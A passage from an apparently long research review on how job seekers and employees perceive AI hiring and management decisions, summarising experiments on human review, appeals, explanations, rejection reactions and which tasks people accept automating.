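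Survey answers of this kind are also inconsistent. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published political-science studies and found that people shown the same pair twice, moments apart, made the same choice only about 75% of the time. If errors are equally likely in every comparison, about 15% of answers are wrong and the measured effects are about 30% too small. Correcting for this would raise the estimated effect of a human deciding with AI advice from 0.29 to about 0.4. It would also raise the upper limit for the appeal's change from 0.022 to about 0.03, which is still inside the bound. However, errors may be more common in some comparisons than in others, and Clayton and colleagues show that correcting for them sometimes weakens or reverses a result.

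The experiment also didn't test a system that made almost no errors. The lowest error rate was 10%, which still leaves plenty of mistakes for an appeal to correct, so the fact that people valued an appeal at that rate fits either account. The data don't show whether applicants would want an appeal against a system that wrongly rejected one qualified person in a thousand.

Other limits affect the size of the effects more than the comparison between them. The safeguards involved no delay or effort. Respondents couldn't reject both systems, so they may have chosen one they disliked. On average, they rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. But the features ranked in much the same order when respondents rated how acceptable each system was on its own. Prolific users are not a random sample of job seekers, so 0.287 is better treated as evidence of a large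 effect than as an estimate for the whole labour market.

### When the decision is about someone else

A much larger conjoint experiment found a weaker preference for humans. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 Americans choose between decision-makers who decided on either bank loans or pretrial release. Respondents saw each decision-maker's rate of loan defaults or of crimes by released defendants, and the separate shares of white and minority people it wrongly refused a loan or held in jail. When the choice was between a human and an algorithm with performance figures drawn from the same range, respondents were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human in the crime scenario and 4.3 points more likely in the loan scenario.

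Better performance could easily outweigh the preference for human involvement. People favored an algorithm as much as a human judge if it led to a crime rate 8 points lower. In the loan scenario, judging by the average effects, a default rate roughly one point lower would have offset the preference.

Respondents in the two experiments were about equally sensitive to wrongful decisions but gave different weight to human involvement. Cutting wrongful detention by 20 points for both groups of defendants would raise a decision-maker's chance of selection by about 0.28, compared with 0.285 for a 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. The weight on human involvement may have differed because Bansak and Paulson's respondents judged decisions about other people, whereas Wang and colleagues asked job seekers how they themselves wanted to be evaluated. It may also have differed because the human replaced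 the algorithm in the earlier study but worked with AI in the hiring study, and some applicants may prefer that combination to either alone. No experiment has yet put the same hiring systems to both applicants and observers, so the explanation remains a guess.

Bansak and Paulson also asked whether humans or algorithms perform better in the real world. In the crime scenario, respondents who thought humans were both fairer and more effective chose the human 63% of the time, and those who thought the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Respondents seem to have carried their prior beliefs into the task even though they were shown performance figures. The job seekers may have done the same. If some of them assumed that a human would make fewer mistakes than the stated rate, part of the 0.287 reflects expected accuracy rather than a preference for human judgement.

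The study also helps explain why the bias audit came last. People may endorse equal treatment of groups in a poll and still choose the system that makes fewer mistakes overall. Respondents valued eliminating a 20-point gap in error rates between white and minority defendants only as much as cutting both groups' wrongful detention rate by 3 points. Yet when Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities, more people named fairness (26%) than a low rate of wrongful detention (20%). The racial gap may have had less influence on respondents' choices because they had to work it out from two figures, although those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

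### Explanations and accuracy

The value of an explanation hardly depended on the error rate in the hiring experiment. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) had found a similar result in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 261 Americans how important it was that an AI system's decisions could be explained in non-technical terms, for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. Hiring was one of five uses they asked about. Average ratings were at least 3.72 on a five-point scale at every accuracy level, but they fell slightly as accuracy rose. The error-correction account predicts this decline, since a system that is usually right needs less checking.

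Nussberger and colleagues then asked participants to position a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not accurate at all. On average, participants favoured accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, both in a sample of 112 people and in a representative sample of 1,344. They favoured it more strongly when the stakes were high or when there were few places to allocate, as in most hiring. The study's definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy sound more desirable.

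In the hiring experiment, too, an explanation (0.128) affected choices less than half as much as the 20-point cut in wrongful rejections. But people don't always value accuracy more than explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who deliberated for five days. The jurors put accuracy first in healthcare, but in the other scenarios they valued explanations as much or more, partly because an explanation can help people improve their prospects. A rejected applicant who learns which qualification she lacks can work towards it before she next applies.

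The slider studies suggest that conjoint effects may overstate how much these differences matter to real applicants. The stakes of a decision shifted answers by 0.42 on the slider's scale when every participant saw both high-stakes and low-stakes versions, but by only 0.28 when each participant saw one version. Side-by-side comparison draws attention to differences, and the job seekers saw their systems side by side eight times. A real applicant usually meets one system at a time.

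### Human oversight that made no difference

The earlier vignette study of lending found no benefit from human oversight, perhaps partly because participants did not compare versions side by side. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about a fictional customer whose bank had rejected a loan application. The 24 versions of the story varied in whether they included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision, and in whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure.

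Human oversight had no detectable effect (p = 0.95), and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about seven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. However, the human in the story had a small role. A bank employee looked at an application only if the algorithm's confidence in its decision was low, so Kim could not assume that anyone had read the file. Studies in which humans have the final say tend to find a difference. For example, in four experiments in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, people in the role of applicants considered algorithm-driven hiring less fair than hiring by humans, whether or not an algorithm assisted them.

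Some participants in the loan study made the same distinction in their own words. Whichever version they had read, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, and 13 wanted a human to make every final decision. Others liked the speed of automation or thought it removed human prejudice. In an exploratory analysis, adding the employee slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the procedure was.

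The right to contest the decision clearly raised perceived fairness, whether or not a human had overseen the original decision. It made no significant difference whether Kim could send new information to the same system or have a different person decide again. But participants felt that Kim had little voice under either option. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's opportunity to be heard at −1.84 without any way to contest the decision, −0.81 with a chance to object and add information, and −0.65 with a new human decision-maker.

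## Does human review after an AI rejection change how applicants take it?

Applicants seem to think better of an employer when a manager reviews their case after an AI system has rejected them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei's 2026 review of research on AI in recruitment, reports this finding from two 2026 studies by Zhou, Li and Cao that combined quantitative and qualitative data. Zhao and Wei give the direction of the effect but not its size. They also point out that applicants' better opinion of the employer doesn't show that the reviewed decision was more accurate or fairer.

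These reactions also matter to employers. Zhao and Wei cite an earlier analysis of 86 samples, in which applicants who thought well of a selection procedure tended to find the organisation more attractive and were more inclined to accept an offer or recommend the employer to others.

Most other experiments on rejected applicants vary who made the original decision, so they offer only indirect evidence of how applicants would react to human review of a rejection. A manager who screens résumés from the start can compare all the applicants, whereas one who reviews a rejection starts with a case the software has already marked as a failure.

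### A human in the original decision

Lavanchy and colleagues ran the four experiments in *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the first, 249 people imagined applying for a job that matched their profile and rated the fairness of the recruitment process from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.95 when a hiring manager screened the résumés, 3.79 when an algorithm screened them alone, and 4.97 when the manager screened them with an algorithm's help. Involving a manager therefore made up only a little over a quarter of the difference between the algorithm's rating and the manager's.

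That is a smaller benefit than the 2026 conjoint experiment might suggest. But every system in that experiment used AI, so respondents could show that they preferred AI with a human to AI alone, not how much they would have preferred a recruiter who used no AI.

In the second experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, 272 participants each read an email from the company's HR department saying whether they had made the shortlist, and only then learned whether an algorithm or a manager had screened the résumés. Even among people who had made the shortlist, those screened by the algorithm rated the fairness of the process at 5.11, compared with 7.30 for those screened by the manager. People who had been turned down also thought algorithmic screening was less fair. People rejected by the manager thought the process was about as fair as people shortlisted by the algorithm did.

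Nearly 40% of the people recruited for these two experiments failed the attention checks, but the results were similar when they were included. The later experiments suggest that the aversion comes partly from a belief that algorithms miss what is distinctive about a candidate. A reviewer could address that worry by reading the whole file rather than just confirming a score.

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people in total. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, and with less interest in working for the organisation. The strength of these associations depended partly on how much of the decision the algorithm made.

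### Feeling like a number

Some applicants also take automated screening as a sign of how the employer would treat them if hired. *The Impact of Algorithmic Resume Screening on Applicants’ Perceptions* reports three preregistered experiments on organisational dehumanisation, which here means an applicant's impression that the company would treat her as an object or a number.

In the first experiment, 249 people read a job advertisement in which either the HR team or an AI system would evaluate their CV. On seven-point scales, people in the AI group scored about 0.74 points higher on dehumanisation and 0.58 higher on their inclination to speak badly of the company. They rated the company 0.46 points less attractive, but their intention to pursue the job was only 0.24 points lower. They may have disliked the employer's methods without wanting the job much less.

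Two further experiments, with 210 and 392 people, also varied whether the applicant passed the screening. The effects appeared in both cases and remained when the researchers controlled for how fair participants thought the procedure was. An employer could presumably persuade applicants that its process is fair and still leave them feeling that they were treated like numbers.

The wording of the first experiment probably exaggerates the difference between humans and software. In the human version, the HR team promised "an in-depth screening", while the software would "automatically select candidates". Some participants may have responded to the promise of careful attention, which a human reviewer with hundreds of files might not give.

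### The hope of persuading someone

People may want a human reviewer because they expect a human to be easier to influence. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people subject to a decision want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers to algorithmic ones.

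This motive differs from wanting errors corrected, because an unqualified applicant can also hope to persuade a reviewer. It may explain why job seekers in the conjoint experiment valued an appeal equally at high and low rates of wrongful rejection, since someone can want a second chance whether or not the first decision was a mistake. Participants weren't asked about this motive, so other explanations are possible.

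If people want influence over the decision, they should value a review that lets them add information more than one in which a manager only rereads the same form. The loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues gives some support to this, since a chance to send new information to the same system raised perceived fairness about as much as a new human decision did.

### An explanation in place of a review

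Many rejected applicants receive neither a review nor a reason. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) notes that employers rarely give feedback, and that rejection letters from nearly 40 years ago used the same vague phrases that frustrate applicants now. Applicants who never hear back are more likely to feel that the employer has failed in its obligations, and many are then reluctant to apply there again.

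An explanation takes far less work to provide than a human review, because software can attach one to every rejection. Explanations also seem to improve applicants' reactions. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 921 working-age Austrians imagined themselves as Ms or Mr Huber, who had applied to be a senior marketing manager. Huber had an unpleasant interview, with questions that felt too personal, and then received a rejection email. In half of the stories, an AI conversational agent conducted the interview and chose who advanced to the next round, and in the other half a human recruiter did both.

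The email either gave no reason or said that the chosen candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field and had also worked in senior management and in the industry. After an AI rejection, this explanation raised participants' ratings of the outcome, the process and their personal treatment, and made them more willing to recommend the company. The table shows two of these measures on a scale from 1 to 5.

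| Rejection | Fairness of the outcome | Willingness to recommend the company |
|---|---|---|
| By AI, no reason | 1.86 | 1.49 |
| By AI, with a reason | 2.18 | 1.86 |
| By a human, no reason | 2.18 | 1.75 |

An AI rejection with a reason thus did about as well as a human rejection without one. The explanation had a larger effect after an AI rejection than after a human one on two of the four measures, the fairness of the outcome and personal treatment. After a human rejection, explaining the decision didn't significantly change how fair the outcome seemed. Perhaps people assume a recruiter has a reason even when they don't hear it.

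Ratings improved from very poor to poor. The highest average on any measure was 2.32, for a human rejection with an explanation, well below the midpoint of 3. The bad interview in the story probably kept ratings low, so an explanation might have a larger or smaller effect after a process that had otherwise gone well.

An explanation gives a qualified applicant a poor substitute for human review, because it can make a mistaken rejection easier to accept without correcting it. It still looks attractive to employers who want to avoid the cost of reviews.

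Assuring applicants that an algorithm is unbiased, without explaining its decision, can make it seem less fair. The University of Kansas's *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler in which nearly 250 people completed an online application exercise and were accepted or rejected for a role they wanted. Some read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This claim improved perceptions of a hiring manager, but when it described an algorithm, perceived fairness "plummeted". Telling applicants why they had failed, for example that they lacked a qualification others had, worked better.

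### When bad news is easier to take from software

Unlike the earlier experiments, Piercy and Baumler's main result was that perceived fairness hardly varied with whether an algorithm, a manager, or a manager with an algorithm had decided. Their participants went through an application exercise rather than only reading about one. But the researchers split fewer than 250 people between three kinds of decision-maker, two outcomes and different descriptions of the process, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

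Chao and Choi found that people saw unfavourable decisions at work as fairer when they came from AI rather than a manager, and were more willing to accept them and carry on working productively. Favourable decisions seemed equally fair from both. The six experiments involved more than 2,500 people, including business students in Asia and working adults from the United States and elsewhere. Participants imagined a workplace dispute in which, for example, a colleague took credit for their work and a bonus or promotion was at stake. Either a manager or an AI system then decided for or against them.

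Chao and Choi say this is because people see AI as unemotional and therefore impartial. The advantage disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

These results are hard to apply to hiring. An employee in a dispute has good reason to fear that her manager will take sides, and software seems to remove that danger. An applicant usually doesn't know the recruiter, so favouritism may worry her less than the chance that software will misread an unusual career. That fits the RAND experiment, where people doubted algorithms more over accuracy than bias. The research on existing employees doesn't all favour software either. CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* warns that employees may see algorithmic management as colder and less human.

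Research on customers falls between these positions. In the eleven studies reported in *Thumbs Up or Down*, people reacted less positively to an acceptance from an algorithm than to one from a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections. The suggested explanation is that people like to take credit for an acceptance, which is easier when a human chose them, but can blame a rejection on outside causes whether a human or an algorithm made the decision.

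"Why Always Me?" (2025), a German experiment by Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, compared people's reactions to human and algorithmic rejections of an online job application. People rejected by a human reported more self-blame and more rumination (going over the rejection again and again) than those rejected by an algorithm. The abstract appears in Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026).

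Both differences were about half a standard deviation. If the answers followed normal distributions, a randomly chosen person from the human group would report more rumination than one from the algorithm group about 64% of the time. The differences may reflect how participants explained the rejections in their own words. They tended to attribute an algorithm's rejection to an impersonal mismatch, such as being better suited to a different task. After a human rejection, they more often concluded that their application was weak or that they were worse than the other candidates.

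The two groups did not differ significantly in their immediate emotions, but the study was probably too small to rule out a difference. The published effect sizes and p-values imply about 130 participants, and negative emotions were somewhat stronger after human rejection (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that human rejection carries greater long-term psychological risks. This is plausible because rumination and self-blame are generally harmful ways of coping, but a reaction to one rejection is weak evidence of long-term effects.

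### "Hurts less" and "seems fairer"

Rejection by software might cause less distress because people think software judges badly. An applicant who believes the program missed her best experience because she used the wrong words would probably call the process unfair, but she would have little reason to doubt her ability. If a manager had read the same application carefully and rejected it, she might think the process fair and feel much worse about herself.

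The Bielefeld and Hong Kong results both seem to favour software, but they are separate objections to human involvement. Arlinghaus and colleagues measured emotions and coping, so their applicants could still have thought the algorithm unfair. Chao and Choi measured fairness and acceptance, and an employee who accepts a decision may be just as disappointed by it. Zhou, Li and Cao's result concerns a third outcome, how applicants feel about the organisation.

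This matters for human review because many reviews will confirm the rejection. An applicant who could have blamed the software then learns that a person reviewed her case and agreed with the rejection. She may think better of the employer but worse of herself. In a study that measured only her opinion of the employer, that review would look like a success.

The reason given in the reply may soften this effect. Huber was told that others had 15 years of experience, which concerns a requirement of the job rather than a personal inadequacy. This resembles the impersonal reasons that people in the Bielefeld study came up with after an algorithm rejected them. A reviewer who gave this kind of reason might spare the applicant some of the self-blame, but none of these experiments tested that.

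Greater acceptance is not always good for the person affected either. Chao and Choi report that people are far less inclined to question or appeal a negative decision when AI makes it. If that also holds in hiring, some applicants whom the software wrongly rejects will never ask for the review that could help them, and the employer will see few complaints. Chao and Choi advise employers to keep human review and formal appeals, and not to use AI's perceived impartiality to push people into accepting unfair outcomes.

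### Review, reasons and the messenger

After an automated rejection, employers can have a person re-examine the case, tell the applicant the reason, or have a person deliver the news without reconsidering the decision. These responses are easy to confuse. The table shows which comparisons researchers have made.

| Comparison | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI rejection with or without a manager's review | Hiring | Better reactions to the organisation with a review (Zhou, Li and Cao, cited by Zhao and Wei) |
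| New decision by a person, or new information sent to the same system | Loan | No significant difference in perceived fairness (Yurrita and colleagues) |
| AI rejection with or without a reason | Hiring | Higher ratings on all four measures with a reason (*Rejected by an AI?*) |
| AI rejection with a reason, or human rejection without one | Hiring | Similar ratings of fairness (*Rejected by an AI?*) |
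| AI rejection delivered by a person or by an automated message | Hiring | Not isolated in any of these experiments |

The Austrian experiment comes closest to comparing explanations with human involvement in hiring. But its human recruiter made the original decision, so it doesn't show how an explained AI rejection would compare with one that a manager had re-examined. The loan experiment independently varied explanations and the right to contest a decision, which suits that question, but its participants were judging what had happened to someone else. In the conjoint experiment, job seekers gave slightly more weight to an appeal than to an explanation, but they had not been rejected when they chose.

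Some evidence suggests that applicants care who delivers a rejection. One person quoted in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* thought less of organisations that sent "impersonal template rejection emails from 'do not reply' email addresses". In the second experiment by Lavanchy and colleagues, the HR department delivered the news regardless of who or what had screened the résumés. The gap in perceived fairness must therefore come from who made the decision, and a friendlier messenger might not remove it. The Austrian study can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the decision-maker, because its AI agent both interviewed Huber and made the decision.

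Outside an experiment, applicants often have to guess whether a person or software rejected them. CUHK Business School describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs over several years and received rejections within minutes or hours. He is suing Workday, whose software handled most of the applications, and alleges that its AI screened him out because of his age, race and disabilities. A signed letter from a manager would do little to convince an applicant that a person had reviewed the application if it arrived too fast for anyone to have read it.

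A study could also compare an automated message with a call from a person who cannot change the result. This would help distinguish the instrumental and relational accounts of procedural justice, because only the relational account predicts that applicants would prefer the call.

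## For which tasks do workers accept an automated decision?

Researchers who study automated employment decisions often claim that people accept software for technical or measurable judgements and resist it for judgements of people. The Eurobarometer results fit this fairly well, since fewer Europeans objected to software that allocates tasks and shifts than to software that assesses performance. Experiments support the claim for hiring, but the pattern is much less clear inside firms.

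### Four management decisions in 2016

The claim draws heavily on *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018). In September 2016, 228 Americans each read about one management decision and rated it. Two of the four decisions needed what Lee called mechanical skills: telling a factory worker which machine part to check, and calling in a café worker for a shift. The other two needed human skills: choosing engineering applicants to interview, and evaluating a call-centre worker from recorded calls. Some participants read that a manager had decided, and others that an algorithm had decided without human intervention. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

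| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Selecting applicants for interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating performance | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Participants saw algorithms as less fair than managers in hiring and evaluation, although Lee had predicted the reverse because human bias has more room to operate in those tasks. They doubted that software could recognise a good candidate or understand a conversation with a customer. Even when they rated the manager and the algorithm similarly, they gave different reasons. They accepted the manager's assignment of maintenance work because assigning work was the manager's job, and the algorithm's because they thought it was impartial.

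The scheduling result is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. Both fairness ratings were below the midpoint of 4, mainly because Riley, the worker in the story, got only a few hours' notice. The study was also too small to show that people found the algorithm and the manager equally fair. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 points in the manager's.

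Some participants pointed out that the algorithm would have no information about how far Riley had to travel or what plans he had already made. Predicting customer numbers is a measurement problem for the employer, but changing a shift can also disrupt a worker's private life. Letting a manager grant exceptions would address that complaint, even if software drew up the rota.

### Code tests, résumés and interviews

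Hiring offers a cleaner comparison, because an employer can automate several assessments that all lead to the same decision. Armstrong and Metaxa (2025), in *Navigating Automated Hiring*, surveyed 448 computer science students at three universities in Philadelphia, 300 of whom were applying for jobs. Each student rated 15 hiring processes, which combined three assessments (a coding test, a résumé review and a behavioural interview) with five levels of automation:

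- A recruitment team decides alone.
- An algorithm decides, and the team reviews every decision.
- An algorithm decides, and the team reviews only the rejections.
- An algorithm decides, and the team reviews only the acceptances.
- An algorithm decides alone.

Students rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each process seemed fair and that they wanted to be evaluated that way. They rated evaluation by the algorithm alone lowest for all three assessments. They tolerated automation most in coding tests and least in interviews. Their willingness to be evaluated was usually slightly lower than their fairness rating, so some considered a process fair but did not want to go through it.

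Fairness ratings depended more on how automated the decision was than on what was being assessed. The published test statistics imply that the level of automation explained about four times as much of the variation in ratings as the type of assessment did, and about five times as much as the interaction between the two. The interaction is relevant to whether people accept automation for some tasks and not others. Both figures assume that the analysis used the same error term throughout. There was a real difference between tasks, but students wanted a person involved even when code was being assessed.

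Human review narrowed but did not close the gap between automated and human decisions. It helped most when the team reviewed rejections, which students rated 0.48 points fairer than reviewing acceptances. They were also 0.43 points more willing to be evaluated that way. One student explained that rejecting a deserving applicant was "a lot worse than advancing an undeserving applicant".

The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment hardly seemed to care whether a person would see the applicants whom the AI rejected. Armstrong and Metaxa told their students exactly which decisions the team would review and showed them all the versions. Both probably made it easier for the students to notice that a person might never see a rejected applicant.

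More surprisingly, students preferred review of acceptances to no review, even though for an individual applicant such review can only take away a place the algorithm has granted. Perhaps they thought it fair to catch unqualified rivals, or wanted a person involved at some point. One asked for "some sort of fail-safe" whether or not the applicant passed.

The interview results are harder to interpret because the format changed along with the decision-maker. In the human version, the applicant talks to a member of the recruitment team. In the automated versions, she records answers to set questions without talking to anyone, even when the team reviews every result, and software analyses her speech, facial expressions, posture and eye movements. Students may have objected to the one-way video or the facial analysis as much as to the automated decision. The résumé scenarios avoid this problem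 because only the reader changes.

Familiarity doesn't obviously explain why students tolerated automated coding tests. Almost all of them (95%) had heard of such tests, but these students rated automated processes about 0.55 points less fair on average than students who hadn't. This comparison is weak evidence because very few students hadn't heard of the tests. Students who had heard of automated video interviews rated automated processes 0.35 points fairer than those who hadn't.

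### Personality tests and the stakes of an interview

A personality inventory, a questionnaire about someone's usual behaviour and attitudes, falls between a coding test and an interview because it produces a score from fixed answers, but the score describes a person. Oostrom, Holtrop and colleagues (2024), in *Applicant reactions to algorithm- versus recruiter-based evaluations of an asynchronous video interview*, told participants that either an algorithm or a recruiter had analysed their recorded interview and their personality inventory. In the first study, of 172 people, those in the algorithm group found the evaluation creepier and less fair. They were also less confident that it could predict performance and less inclined to accept the feedback. A second study, of 276 people, again found lower ratings of fairness and predictive value for the algorithm.

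The same evaluator handled both assessments, so the results don't show whether people mind automated scoring less for a questionnaire than for an interview. The second study gave tentative evidence that it made no difference whether the algorithm analysed what applicants said or their nonverbal behaviour. If that finding holds, applicants would probably still object to automated interviews that didn't analyse their faces.

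The stakes of the interview may matter more. *Highly-automated job interviews* (Langer, König and Papathanasiou, 2019) compared reactions to automated interviews in high-stakes and low-stakes settings among 123 participants in Germany. When the interview was for personnel selection, participants felt less in control if it was automated. They also found automation less acceptable, partly because they felt less like they were dealing with another person.

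In all 15 Philadelphia scenarios, however, the same thing was at stake, which was whether the applicant advanced to the next phase. Students still objected less to automating the coding test than the interview, so high stakes can't explain the difference. Something about the judgement itself, or the way the employer made it, must have mattered.

### Promotion, pay and dismissal

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) tested whether people object more to algorithms that choose whom to lay off than to algorithms that choose whom to promote, as they should if stakes were their main concern. The 199 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had chosen the workers. On a seven-point fairness scale, the algorithm averaged 4.21 and the managers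 4.92. Participants rated promotions as fairer than layoffs, but the gap between algorithm and managers did not differ significantly between the two. With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Oostrom and colleagues also found that the effect of using an algorithm did not depend on whether the selection decision was favourable. But Chao and Choi's *For me or against me?* found that people in workplace disputes thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI. People may worry less about a manager taking sides in a selection test or a round of layoffs, although managers can have favourites there too.

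The most realistic of these experiments found the smallest gap. Newman and colleagues surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university who knew that changes to personnel practices were coming. The employees read about a new process in which either an algorithm or a human resources team would decide on promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. They rated the algorithm's fairness at 3.35 out of 7 and the team's at 3.52. The difference was 0.17 points, compared with 2.72 in Lee's call-centre scenario.

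The university employees may have disliked any centralised process, since they rated both versions below the midpoint. Lee's participants rated the call-centre manager 6.11, so an algorithm had much more room to score lower. Only about 16% of the invited employees answered the university survey, and they may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

The university experiment also tested whether measurable criteria make algorithms more acceptable. Some employees read that the process would consider factors such as profitability, hours worked and project completion, while others read that it would consider leadership, attitudes towards others and potential for growth. Using the numerical criteria did not narrow the gap between employees' ratings of the algorithm and the human team. Employees disliked those criteria whoever applied them, and they rated the algorithm that used them as the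 least fair of the four processes.

People may accept automated measurement only when they agree that it measures the right thing. Hours worked are easy to count, but an employee may not think they are a good measure of her work. In a coding test, the software measures whether the program works, which is much closer to what the employer wants to know.

Human involvement at the end of an automated process may not make it seem as fair as a process led by people. In an experiment by Newman and colleagues, 189 people judged how a company set its annual bonuses. In four versions of the process, the human resources team decided alone, decided with the option of consulting an algorithm, could adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10%, or played no part. Participants rated the two processes led by the algorithm about half a standard deviation less fair than the two led by people.

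Unlike the forecasters studied by Dietvorst and colleagues, an employee waiting for a bonus doesn't adjust the algorithm's result herself, and she can't assume that a team allowed to adjust it by 10% will look closely at her work.

### Competence, context and checking

One explanation for the differences between tasks is that people object to software when they think it does the job badly. Before the main experiment, Lee asked 21 people who would perform each task better, on a scale from 1 (algorithms) to 3 (human managers). They gave work assignment 1.4, scheduling 1.65, hiring 2.5 and evaluation 2.9. In the main experiment, the gap in perceived fairness between managers' and algorithms' decisions grew in the same order. Four tasks are too few to prove much, but participants also gave reasons that fit this explanation. One worried that an applicant with a great résumé might "not hit the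 key phrases".

Newman and colleagues offer a more specific account, which they call algorithmic reductionism. People think that software turns their qualities into numbers and can't put those numbers in context. In one experiment, 197 undergraduates read about performance reviews for sales staff. The reviews drew on sales figures, customer surveys, and a video in which employees explained their achievements and difficulties over the year. The criteria were the same whether a manager or an algorithm conducted the review.

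The students still thought the algorithm's review was less fair (3.87 compared with 4.35 out of 7). They agreed more with statements such as "this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number", and were less confident that the algorithm would consider how the factors fitted together. Participants in the layoffs and promotions experiment guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (an average of 7.5 compared with 6.0), but they expected it to pay less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

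This explanation overlaps with how competent people think the software is. Some people would presumably stop objecting if they believed software could understand an unusual career or a difficult year. Others may dislike being scored at all, however well the software does it. The statistical analysis can't fully separate these groups, because people who already thought the process unfair may have been more willing to agree that it would reduce them to a number.

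Google's engineers may have belonged to the second group. Newman and colleagues recount that the company's People Analytics department proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. Management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and equally accurate, but the engineers rejected them. A poor understanding of software is unlikely to have been the reason. The head of the department concluded that the company "should let people make people decisions".

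Applicants may also accept automated coding tests because they can check the result. Someone who fails can run the program again to see whether it works, but there is no answer key for a "fit" score. One Philadelphia student made the related point that a résumé is "much harder to quantify" than code. But coding tests are also more technical and less personal than résumés or interviews, and none of these experiments varied checkability separately.

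Disclosing the criteria isn't enough on its own to make people accept an automated decision. The students in the performance review experiment knew what the algorithm would consider and still rated it less fair. Pomrehn and Wehner (2025), in *Employee Affective Reactions to Algorithmic Management*, found that a detailed description of the criteria barely changed how employees reacted to algorithmic decisions. When a human manager decided, the extra detail made reactions worse. Some of the descriptions mentioned speech rate and body movements, which people may find intrusive whether a manager or an algorithm is watching. People couldn't check a result or correct a mistake in either experiment.

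### Has the boundary moved?

AI systems have become far better at interpreting language since 2016, but the few recent results don't show that people have become much more open to automated résumé reviews and performance evaluations. This suggests that acceptance doesn't depend only on what the systems can do.

Pomrehn and Wehner came closest to repeating Lee's experiment. They surveyed 354 employees in Germany and adapted two of Lee's scenarios, work allocation and performance evaluation. They added a third, in which a manager or an algorithm decided who would receive training. They expected people to mind algorithms least in work allocation, the most mechanical of the three.

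They found the reverse on one of their main measures, whether employees felt they had an opportunity to show their abilities. When employees were given little detail about the criteria, replacing the manager with an algorithm lowered this rating on a five-point scale by 1.24 points for work allocation, 0.79 for performance evaluation and 0.30 for training allocation. Algorithmic work allocation received about the same rating as algorithmic performance evaluation. The effect of using an algorithm on privacy concerns and on how creepy the decision felt did not vary significantly between the three tasks.

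The result doesn't show that opinion has changed since Lee's study, because the country and the measures also differed. Pomrehn and Wehner suggest that German employees may see work allocation as part of their relationship with a supervisor, and that online learning may have made algorithms more familiar in training. The question about showing one's abilities may also have affected the ratings. An employee who always gets routine tasks has little chance to show what she can do, even if the software divides the work evenly. She could think the allocation is fair and still give it a low rating on this measure.

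In hiring, the older pattern seems to persist. The front-line workers in Fountain's June 2026 survey were more comfortable with AI scheduling interviews than with AI screening candidates, though scheduling an interview is a much smaller decision than assigning someone's shifts. The Philadelphia students also distinguished between technical and personal assessments, but Armstrong and Metaxa registered their study in 2023, so the students may have had weaker systems in mind than employers use now. Repeating Lee's four scenarios with a comparable American sample would be the simplest way to find out whether views have changed, but no study has done this.

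## Do applicants avoid AI when a real job is at stake?

Most applicants seem willing to talk to an AI interviewer if a person still makes the hiring decision. In a field experiment with applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines, 78% of those offered a choice between a human and an AI interviewer chose the AI. But people are much less willing to record answers without an interviewer. When a US employer asked applicants for technology jobs to do this, fewer than half as many continued as when it only asked them to confirm their interest.

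### An AI interviewer and a human decision

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested AI interviews with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The August 2025 version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) gives the detailed figures, including those on applicants' choices.

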